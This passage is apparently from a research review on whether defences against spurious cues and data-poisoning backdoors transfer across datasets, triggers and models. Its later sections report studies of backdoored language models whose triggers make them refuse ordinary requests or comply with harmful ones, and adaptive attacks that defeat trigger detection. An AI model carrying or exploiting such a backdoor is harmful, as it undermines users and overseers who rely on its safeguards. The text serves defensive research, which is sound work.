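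Labelling more cues did not solve the problem for most defences. Shrestha and colleagues added labels one cue at a time, starting with those ERM relied on most. ERM scored 42.0%, compared with 10% for guessing.

| Method | One cue labelled | Two cues | Three cues | All seven cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 21.5% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 44.0% |
| GroupDRO | 25.2% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| RUBi | 34.5% | 27.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
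| LNL | 44.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| IRM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 24.9% | 21.8% |

Seven cues with ten values each have ten million combinations, so most possible groups are empty. Reweighting may have recovered because most images with several non-matching cues then have few if any other images in their group, so they receive similar weights.

### Changing the mix of groups in the tuning set

To study the effect of the tuning set, Shrestha and colleagues defined a score that can give more or less weight to rare groups:

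Acc(α) = Σ_g (p_g^α × Acc_g) / Σ_g p_g^α

Here p_g is the group's share of the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on it. With α = 1, groups count in proportion to their size, and with α = 0 they count equally. Negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the original imbalance. In the invented Waterbirds example, with training shares for p_g, the weak penalty scores higher at α = 1 (97.5% against 92.7%), while the strong penalty scores higher at α = 0 (88.5% against 85.0%).

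They trained nine versions of each method and chose among them with values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, the choice mattered most for reweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi, the three defences with cue labels that had improved on ERM. Their accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied widely. IRM and LNL varied least, but they had not improved on ERM.

Learning from Failure was sensitive to a setting called γ, which controls how strongly its first model favours easy examples. The original paper used 0.7 in every experiment, but Shrestha and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best on CelebA, 0.5 on Biased MNIST and 0.7 on GQA-OOD. On CelebA, 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others.

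The study's own tuning has limits too. On Biased MNIST, each defence's settings were chosen with only the distractors' shape labelled, then reused when other cues had labels. The best learning rate for every method was the highest one tried, so a wider search might have changed the scores.

### A 2026 test with two minority images per group

The tuning sets in these experiments were fairly large. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five defences under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. They trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, with ERM on each dataset and then tried to correct it with the defences.

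Two of the five defences, DFR and GroupDRO, were familiar. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use labelled examples to find a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction from the representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. An image generator changes each picture just enough to flip the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, such as a watermark, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

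The experiments used five sources of images:

- **Squares:** synthetic pictures in which the brightness of a small square decides the class and the brightness of the background is the cue.
- **Smiling:** CelebA faces with an added watermark, whose opacity is the cue.
- **Blond:** CelebA faces, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue slides from two hospitals, with a different colour cast at each.
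- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a natural cue to their stage of growth.

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class had the same cue value, and the other class was split evenly between cue values. These datasets had 800 images for training and 200 for tuning, so each minority group had eight training images and two tuning images. The test sets were much larger.

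The table gives mean accuracy over the four groups, with true group labels for the defences that need them.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
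| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

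CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it did not change mean accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging whether an altered tissue slide is realistic requires an expert.

The comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. This gave CFKD information about the core feature that the other defences lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images instead of the separate data that its developers recommend. In most cases the network already classified all of these images correctly, which left DFR almost no error to learn from.

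Delzer and Bender also tried replacing true group labels with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes heatmaps of the pixels that influence each answer and clusters similar heatmaps, and a person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. The method produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It was nearly perfect on Squares but failed on both versions of Blond. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there.

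With these labels, scores usually fell, but some rose. RR-ClArC dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where it scored below the uncorrected network. On symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Less accurate labels should not improve a defence, and Delzer and Bender think the tiny tuning sets are the most likely reason for such fluctuations.

Suppose the tuning set in the invented Waterbirds example contains just two waterbirds on land, and the two models' errors are independent. The model with the weak penalty, whose true accuracy on this group is 55%, will beat the more accurate model with the strong penalty 12% of the time and tie with it 36% of the time. Searching over many models makes a misleading score more likely. A poor model that gets 20% of a group right will classify both images correctly 4% of the time. Among 100 such models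 with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 98%.

This happened with P-ClArC, which removes the cue at a particular layer of the network. On asymmetric Blond, the first layer scored best on the tuning set, but the sixth gave the best test score. On Follicles, which had more tuning images, the chosen settings scored 76.6%, while changing only the method of calculating the cue's direction would have given 81.1%. DFR and GroupDRO had fewer settings to search, so they had fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on the tuning set by luck.

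Tuning on overall performance instead of worst-group performance is one way to reduce the noise. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning across many groups, found that with 260 training examples, tuning on worst-group loss could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning on overall loss. With 26,000 examples, tuning on worst-group loss worked as intended. But when a strong shortcut is present, overall performance is higher for models that use it, so tuning a defence this way on a small dataset reduces noise but introduces a bias towards those models.

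### Telling three failures apart

A defence that does well on shortcut A and badly on shortcut B may not transfer, or it may need different settings to work on B. It may also never have had much of an advantage, because the researchers had not tuned the ERM baseline properly. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) similarly splits a method's error into components, because researchers cannot tell from standard benchmarks why a method does poorly.

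An experiment can distinguish these cases by training the defence on B twice, once with settings chosen on A and once with settings chosen on B. ERM needs to be trained and tuned the same way, with the same number of trials and the same labels for tuning. The table gives invented worst-group accuracies on B. ERM is assumed to do equally well with default settings and with those chosen on A, which keeps the table short.

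| Explanation | ERM, default settings | ERM, tuned on B | Defence, settings from A | Defence, tuned on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence and its settings transfer | 60% | 64% | 79% | 80% |
| The defence does not transfer | 60% | 64% | 61% | 65% |
| The settings do not transfer | 60% | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| The baseline was undertuned | 60% | 78% | 78% | 79% |

In the last row, the defence scores 19 points higher than default ERM, but 18 of those points come from tuning. The same check on A would show whether the original gain was real. Researchers should also repeat the whole search, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did three times, because one method may have done better by chance in its trials.

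Waterbirds is a real example of a weak baseline. Just Train Twice beat ERM by 14 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but when Idrissi and colleagues ran a larger search, ERM scored 85.5% and Just Train Twice 85.6%. Tuning does not explain every drop in Just Train Twice's advantage, however. On MultiNLI, ERM scored about the same in both studies, while Just Train Twice scored five points lower in the second. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice still led ERM by 6.5 points in the second study.

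RR-ClArC is another defence whose settings do not transfer. It usually came second when Delzer and Bender tuned it separately on each dataset, but settings that worked on one dataset could fail completely on another, even when the two were symmetric and asymmetric versions of the same images.

GroupDRO's low score on Biased MNIST looks more like a failure of the defence than of its tuning. With the distractors' shape labelled, GroupDRO scored 25.2%, against 42.0% for ERM, even though its settings were chosen for that case. Some doubt remains because the learning rates tried covered only a narrow range.

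Tuning on B requires group labels for B, so a good score in the last column shows only that suitable settings exist. Someone facing an unknown shortcut could not tune this way and would get the score in the second-to-last column. The same applies to a backdoor defence tuned with examples of the attacker's trigger.

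## Do backdoor defences still work when the trigger changes?

Many backdoor defences work against some triggers but not others. Tuning them helps little, because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure accuracy on clean images but not the attack success rate. The defence therefore has to work on an unknown trigger with settings chosen in advance.

### How triggers vary

Backdoor attacks differ in what the trigger looks like, whether it changes from one input to the next, and what the attacker does to the labels. Each departure from the simplest kind of attack makes an assumption behind some defences less reliable.

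| Feature | Simplest form | Alternative | Assumption that the alternative strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A small patch | A pattern over the whole image | A small change is enough to set off the backdoor (Neural Cleanse) |
| Visibility | Obvious to the eye | Too faint to notice | People can find poisoned images by looking |
| Consistency | The same in every image | Different in each image | Poisoned images share one feature (Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signatures) |
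| Labels | The attacker changes them to the target class | The attacker leaves the true labels in place | Poisoned images look mislabelled |
| Attacker's access | Training data only | The whole training process | The defender can inspect the poisoned data |

BadNets, one of the first attacks, uses the simplest form of every feature. Later attacks use other combinations of forms. For example, Blended lays the same faint picture over every image, while SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image.

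### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 16 attacks and 27 defences, and has become the standard toolkit for image backdoors. The paper tests 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures from 200 classes). The results cover 11,492 evaluations, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training data poisoned.

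Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, the toolkit measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. A defended model might classify a triggered image of a dog as a frog instead of an aeroplane, in which case the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. Defences that stopped an attack mostly restored the right answer on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but often didn't on the two datasets with more classes.

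Wu and colleagues also combine the two main scores into a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The rating penalises defences too lightly for ruining the model, especially on hard datasets. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 0% by reducing the model's predictions to random guesses. On CIFAR-10, where one of the networks normally has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, the rating would be 0.57. On Tiny ImageNet, where the same network's clean accuracy is normally 57.8%, it would be 0.70.

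Most defences removed BadNets easily. Blended was much harder to remove, with low ratings on all four datasets for every defence Wu and colleagues used. ANP, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, did well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, and its results depended heavily on how much it pruned. The filters Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering were ineffective on every dataset.

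Poisoning more of the data did not always make an attack harder to stop. The defence ABL picks out the training images whose loss falls fastest, then makes the model unlearn them. It picked out 500 images when tested against an attack on CIFAR-10 that kept the true labels. When 5% of the data was poisoned, none of those 500 images were poisoned, so the defence could not work. When 10% was poisoned, all 500 images it picked out were poisoned.

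The toolkit also shows that a backdoor can respond to triggers its attacker never used in training. On CIFAR-10, a patch that Wu and colleagues planted in the top left corner also worked in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

### Sixteen methods against eight attacks

Dunnett and colleagues used the same toolkit for an independent comparison of 16 methods that remove a backdoor from a trained model. They ran 122,236 experiments across eight attacks, three datasets and four networks, giving the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class.

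They agree with Wu and colleagues that Blended is among the hardest attacks to stop, and they say the same of SSBA. BNP, a pruning method, did well against an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, but did worst among the leading methods against Blended.

The two studies differ on BadNets. Dunnett and colleagues found that most methods gave widely varying results against this simple patch. The studies may differ because Dunnett and colleagues gave defenders less clean data than BackdoorBench did. Several defences in BackdoorBench used 5% of the training set, or 250 images per class on CIFAR-10.

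They also found that the share of poisoned data made little difference to most methods, although they did not test shares below 1%. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning, was an exception and did worse when less of the data was poisoned.

Most methods did better against triggers that vary between images than against fixed ones, even though varying triggers should be harder to remove if defences rely on a shared pattern. This may be partly because several recent methods specifically target varying triggers. But the category is a poor predictor of how well defences work against any particular attack, since SSBA's trigger varies between images and Blended's does not.

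Matching a defence's assumption to the trigger did not reliably help either. Some defences reconstruct the trigger by looking for a change to a few pixels, and others by looking for a faint change across the image. Dunnett and colleagues found that the few-pixel defences had no clear advantage against patches, and that the faint-change defences often failed against smooth patterns such as Blended. The evidence on patches is thin because they tested only one few-pixel defence, Neural Cleanse, and only on CIFAR-10.

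Most of the newer methods were no better overall than two baselines from 2018. No pruning method had a better median result than Fine-Pruning. Among methods that retrain the model, only FT-SAM and SAU removed backdoors better than plain fine-tuning on clean images, and both reduced clean accuracy more. Members of the BackdoorBench team developed both methods, so the toolkit's default settings may favour them. However, another method from the same team, NPD, did not beat its baseline.

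### What 183 papers tested

The way defences are usually tested helps explain why results from the original papers hold up poorly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. They found that 73% of the defences had results on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K, the full-sized collection with 1,000 classes. In their conclusion they write that 73% had results only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which looks like a slip because they also found that most papers used three datasets.

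The papers most often tested the BadNets and Blended attacks, both from 2017. Attackers who adapt to the defence appeared in 58% of the papers. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They list 16 defences, which matches their abstract, but give the number as 15 elsewhere. They also measured each attack without any defence. The table shows the average attack success rate over four networks.

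| Attack and trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Blended, a faint picture over the whole image | 100% | 59% | 88% |
| WaNet, a slight bending of the image | 78% | 43% | 54% |
| AdvDoor, one faint pattern for all images | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Narcissus, which keeps the true labels | 0% | 69% | 1% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so a low attack success rate there does not show that a defence works. An attacker who keeps the true labels can poison only images from the target class. In ImageNet-1K that is about 0.1% of the data, which may be why Narcissus failed there. Similarly, a defence that leaves WaNet with a 43% success rate on CIFAR-100 has not weakened the attack.

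### Defences that stop patches but not other triggers

The differences between triggers were clearest on CIFAR-100. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images and uses it to correct the original. PDB plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. Against patches and simple overlays, these two defences cut the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. But their average attack success rates over all the triggers were between 20% and 37%, depending on how much data the attacker poisoned, so some other triggers must have succeeded far more often.

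Narcissus was especially hard to stop. Two defences, AIBD and Metasift, reduced its success but also cut clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace, which steers the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part, offered a better compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. In a separate test, methods that only detect backdoors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on several networks but missed Narcissus whenever the attack had worked.

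A defence that works against a sophisticated trigger can also fail against a crude one. BadNets, which uses a crude trigger, still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against compatibility clustering, a defence that tries to separate clean from poisoned data before training.

### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K

Changing the dataset made even more difference than changing the trigger. The table gives averages over triggers and networks, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Without an attack or a defence, clean accuracy averaged 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

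| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU, which trains against worst-case patterns | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
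| BadExpert, which flags triggered inputs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Metasift, which picks out clean training data | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, so the attack success rate there means little. Metasift did poorly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. Choosing a defence by its CIFAR-100 results would have ruled out Metasift.

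The averages are not strictly comparable because they leave out failed runs, and the ImageNet-1K averages also leave out attacks that did not work on that dataset. Results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace held attack success to about 7% with one convolutional network, but only to about 51% with a vision transformer.

Several defences did harm even when there was no attack. With clean training data, I-BAU lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 39.6% and Metasift lowered it to 12.6%. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack took place risks losing accuracy for no benefit.

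Abad and colleagues propose scoring a defence's consistency by taking the attack success rate on each dataset and averaging the rates' distances from their mean. Rates of 10%, 20% and 60% have a mean of 30%, so the score would be 20 percentage points. Lower is meant to be better, but a defence that let every attack through on every dataset would score zero, the best possible score. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored best, but two of them lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K and the third did not run on it.

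All these experiments used each defence's default settings. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that it probably understates what several defences can do. NAD could therefore have collapsed on ImageNet-1K because its default settings don't transfer to that dataset, rather than because the method itself doesn't work there.

A defence's measured success can also depend on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

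### Triggers in language models

In language models, a trigger can be a word, a phrase or a topic, and the planted behaviour can be much more than a wrong label. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight attacks on models that write free text. Five poison the training data, and the other three edit the model's weights, alter its internal activations or tamper with the reasoning examples in its prompt.

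The table shows how often the five poisoning attacks succeeded when the trigger was present, averaged over four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to change the tone of its answers, refuse ordinary requests, or comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking).

| Attack and trigger | Changed tone | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a single word | 79% | 92% | 89% |
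| VPI, a topic | 52% | 94% | 87% |
| Sleeper, a phrase such as a date | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| MTBA, several words | 19% | 92% | 85% |
| CTBA, a combination of words spread through the prompt | 81% | 85% | 88% |

The trigger made a large difference to attacks on tone but hardly any to jailbreaking. A defence that left the Sleeper attack on tone with a 10% success rate would not have been useful. The jailbreaking scores need a baseline as well, because the poisoned models also complied with 30% to 38% of harmful requests without the trigger. Mistral-7B, one of the four models, complied with 84% before poisoning.

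Li and colleagues also assembled seven defences and concluded that existing methods are largely ineffective at detecting or removing these backdoors, particularly those used for jailbreaking. Larger models were more resistant to backdoors planted by editing their weights, while models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable to those planted through tampered reasoning examples.

### Can a defender recover the trigger?

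A defender who could find a backdoor's trigger could test whether a defence had removed the backdoor. To measure how often defenders can find the trigger, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in *ToxScreen*. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

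The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one at a time, to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that construct a trigger from the model's gradients never recovered the planted one, but they found other strings that also made the model misbehave.

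Hughes and colleagues gave the search two advantages that a real defender might lack. They included the planted trigger in the pool of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary with more computation, but that pool would still not contain a trigger made up of several words.

Even ranking first can be meaningless. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the planted trigger hardly stood out. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easily manipulated is itself suspicious, even if the defender never finds the trigger.

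They therefore added a second test. It measures σ, the strength of the link between the input, the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. For a candidate c, they compare σ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

When a model refuses a harmful request normally, σ is large. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ falls and ρ is low. Most strings that merely jailbreak the model lower ρ less. Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most false alarms and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

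Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify exactly. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then also triggered the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. A defence that removed only the original phrases could leave these other triggers working. In another attack, the trigger was any discussion of a particular person, so there was no fixed wording to search for.

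Whether a defence works can also depend on the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested a form of pruning that removes half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. For backdoors that suppress refusals, the attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that change tone, removing half of the heads or of another type of component cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, but general knowledge scores fell to a similar degree. With 90% removed, attack success on tone rose to between 61% and 81%. These models scored at about chance on the knowledge test, so the automated judge may partly have been rating incoherent text.

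None of these searches was tested against an attacker who knew about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before building the triggers used to test it, which guards against tuning to a known trigger. But two attacks designed around the method defeated it. One exploited the limits of the region that the method scans and reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models. The other trained the model to keep the method's own score low and reduced recovery to 0 of 2 at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere.

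## Do defences for text models hold up beyond the cue they target?

Text defences usually reduce a model's reliance on the cue they target, but the model often switches to a cue they do not address. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

### Hypothesis-only models and HANS

The label in this task describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should not reveal it. Yet in 2018 several research groups found that classifiers given only the hypothesis did far better than chance. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, point to negation words, the cue described earlier. Four of the ten strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, were negation words. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, negation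 words in a claim similarly help predict its label even without the evidence.

In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released HANS, which tests a different cue. In ordinary training data, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often follows from the premise. HANS contains 30,000 pairs with this overlap, and in half of them the hypothesis does not follow. The pairs cover three rules that a model might have learned, shown here with invented examples.

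| Rule: answer "entailment" if | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The premise contains every word of the hypothesis | The pilot thanked the nurse | The nurse thanked the pilot |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The nurse beside the pilot laughed | The pilot laughed |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | If the pilot waits, the nurse leaves | The pilot waits |

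A model that follows these rules gets one half of HANS right and the other half wrong. Alavi trained BERT with ERM on MultiNLI, and the model scored 84.6% on ordinary test pairs but only 20.0% on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

Researchers then used both findings to build defences. A hypothesis-only or overlap-only classifier can serve as the bias-only model in Clark and colleagues' method. A higher HANS score became the usual evidence that a defence worked, but it cannot show what the model relies on instead of word overlap.

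### A second cue hidden from the defence

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets to test whether defences hold up beyond the cue they target. Three use pairs of number sequences, and three use pairs of English sentences. Each dataset has two planted cues, but the defence is given information about only one.

In the number tasks, the known cue is a single token. The researchers inserted a "1" into some examples of one class and a "2" into some examples of the other. The hidden cue is a number shared by the two sequences, which is the last number in one class and the second-to-last in the other. The English tasks have similar cues, such as particular words and matching phrases.

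They trained BERT with ERM and with three defences. Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the known cue explains, and the product of experts multiplies probabilities, as described earlier. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate the ordinary one, but with less confidence on examples that the cue explains. If the ordinary model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the cue alone gives it 80%, the new model's target is 61%.

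Ravichander and colleagues measured how often a model's answer agreed with each cue when the cue was independent of the right answer. A model that ignores the cue scores about 50%. Agreement with the known cue was 85–99% with ERM and 47–50% with the first two defences, so both defences worked as designed. The table shows agreement with the hidden cue.

| Task | ERM | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | ERM's accuracy on examples with neither cue |
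|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100.0% |
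| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 50.2% |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased agreement with the hidden cue on every task. On the two tasks that BERT had not learned at all, it came to follow the hidden cue in almost every answer. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because BERT was perfect at "and" and "or" when neither cue was present but still followed the hidden cue 90.4% of the time after reweighting.

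Ravichander and colleagues write that reliance on the hidden cue rose consistently, but confidence regularisation lowered it on three of the six tasks. The increases have two possible explanations, which produce the same errors. The model may give the hidden cue more weight, or the hidden cue may determine more answers only because the known cue no longer outweighs it, as in Alavi's linear theory.

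The researchers also removed the hidden cue from the training data, leaving only the planted shortcut that the defence targeted. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed between 50% and 53%, so BERT still could not do either task without a shortcut. On sums, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 69.8%.

These datasets are small and artificial, with at most two planted cues, although the researchers got similar results with a larger model, DeBERTa. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports a related pattern for social stereotypes. It tested four debiasing methods on ten language models, and reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often affected others, such as racial or religious bias.

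### Information that a model holds but may not use

Mendelson and Belinkov looked inside defended models instead of at their answers. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from a model's internal representation whether a pair contained a given cue, such as word overlap. They then measured how much the representation helped:

compression = (bits needed to send the probe's labels without the representation) / (bits needed with it)

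Encoding a balanced yes-or-no label takes one bit without the representation. A compression of 4 means the representation reduces this to a quarter of a bit per label. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

The table shows selected results for BERT models trained on MultiNLI. Debiased focal loss, the defence in the last row, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability that a biased model assigns to the right answer and γ controls the strength of the correction. In this version, the biased model is a much smaller language model.

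| Model | Compression, word overlap | HANS accuracy, word overlap | Compression, run of words | HANS accuracy, run of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts with listed overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The HANS scores cover only pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. All the defences improved these scores but also made the cue easier to extract. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 made the cue even easier to extract.

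Mendelson and Belinkov compared the gains in robustness with compression across seven combinations of dataset and cue. The correlation was positive in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in one (−0.26), with each based on only six to eight models. Some individual defences were also exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation raised HANS accuracy on word overlap from 48.4% to 62.0% while lowering compression from 4.6 to 4.2. A model can therefore answer better without its representation holding more information about the cue.

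A model can encode a cue without using it. If a model's last layer gave word overlap a weight of zero, a probe could still detect overlap perfectly, because the probe is a separate classifier with its own weights. A model may even need to register the overlap to check the word order more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the extra information is not necessarily harmful. But it could make the shortcut easier to relearn if someone later retrained the last layer on biased data. The experiments by Ravichander and colleagues give more direct evidence that models use a shortcut, because they measured the models' answers.

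### Seven types of text shortcut

Word overlap and negation are only two of the cues that text can contain. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark with seven types in three families:

- **Occurrence:** a single term ("honestly"), any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or a category (the name of a country as opposed to a city).
- **Style:** formal or casual language, or imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway.
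- **Concept:** whether a beer review also discusses aroma or appearance, or whether its opinion of the aroma matches its opinion of the palate, which is the opinion the model must predict.

They planted the first five types in Yelp reviews and in short texts labelled with emotions, and the concept cues in beer reviews. For the two style cues, they used a language model to rewrite the texts. For the single term, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. For the category cue, the test used countries and cities that were not in the training data, so a model could not rely on memorised names.

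The researchers compared BERT with three defences. A2R and causal rationalisation (CR) select the parts of a text that justify the label, with A2R selecting whole sentences. The third defence, AFR, first trains BERT normally, then retrains its last layer with more weight on examples that resemble minority groups. The table shows macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. In each cell, the first number is for the original pattern and the second is for the reversed one.

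| Shortcut type | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term (Yelp) | 62.5 / 31.4 | 53.6 / 43.8 | 53.3 / 32.4 | 63.8 / 32.9 |
| Synonyms (Yelp) | 63.4 / 43.1 | 50.8 / 45.9 | 52.3 / 37.0 | 64.1 / 42.3 |
| Category (Yelp) | 65.2 / 31.8 | 50.5 / 50.1 | 55.6 / 38.3 | 64.3 / 35.4 |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 61.2 / 39.7 | 51.1 / 19.1 | 51.6 / 41.3 | 60.4 / 40.5 |
| Author's style (Yelp) | 60.5 / 27.1 | 48.9 / 12.7 | 49.6 / 28.0 | 59.8 / 28.2 |
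| Concept mentioned (beer) | 78.6 / 65.8 | 66.3 / 47.4 | 68.0 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 61.2 |
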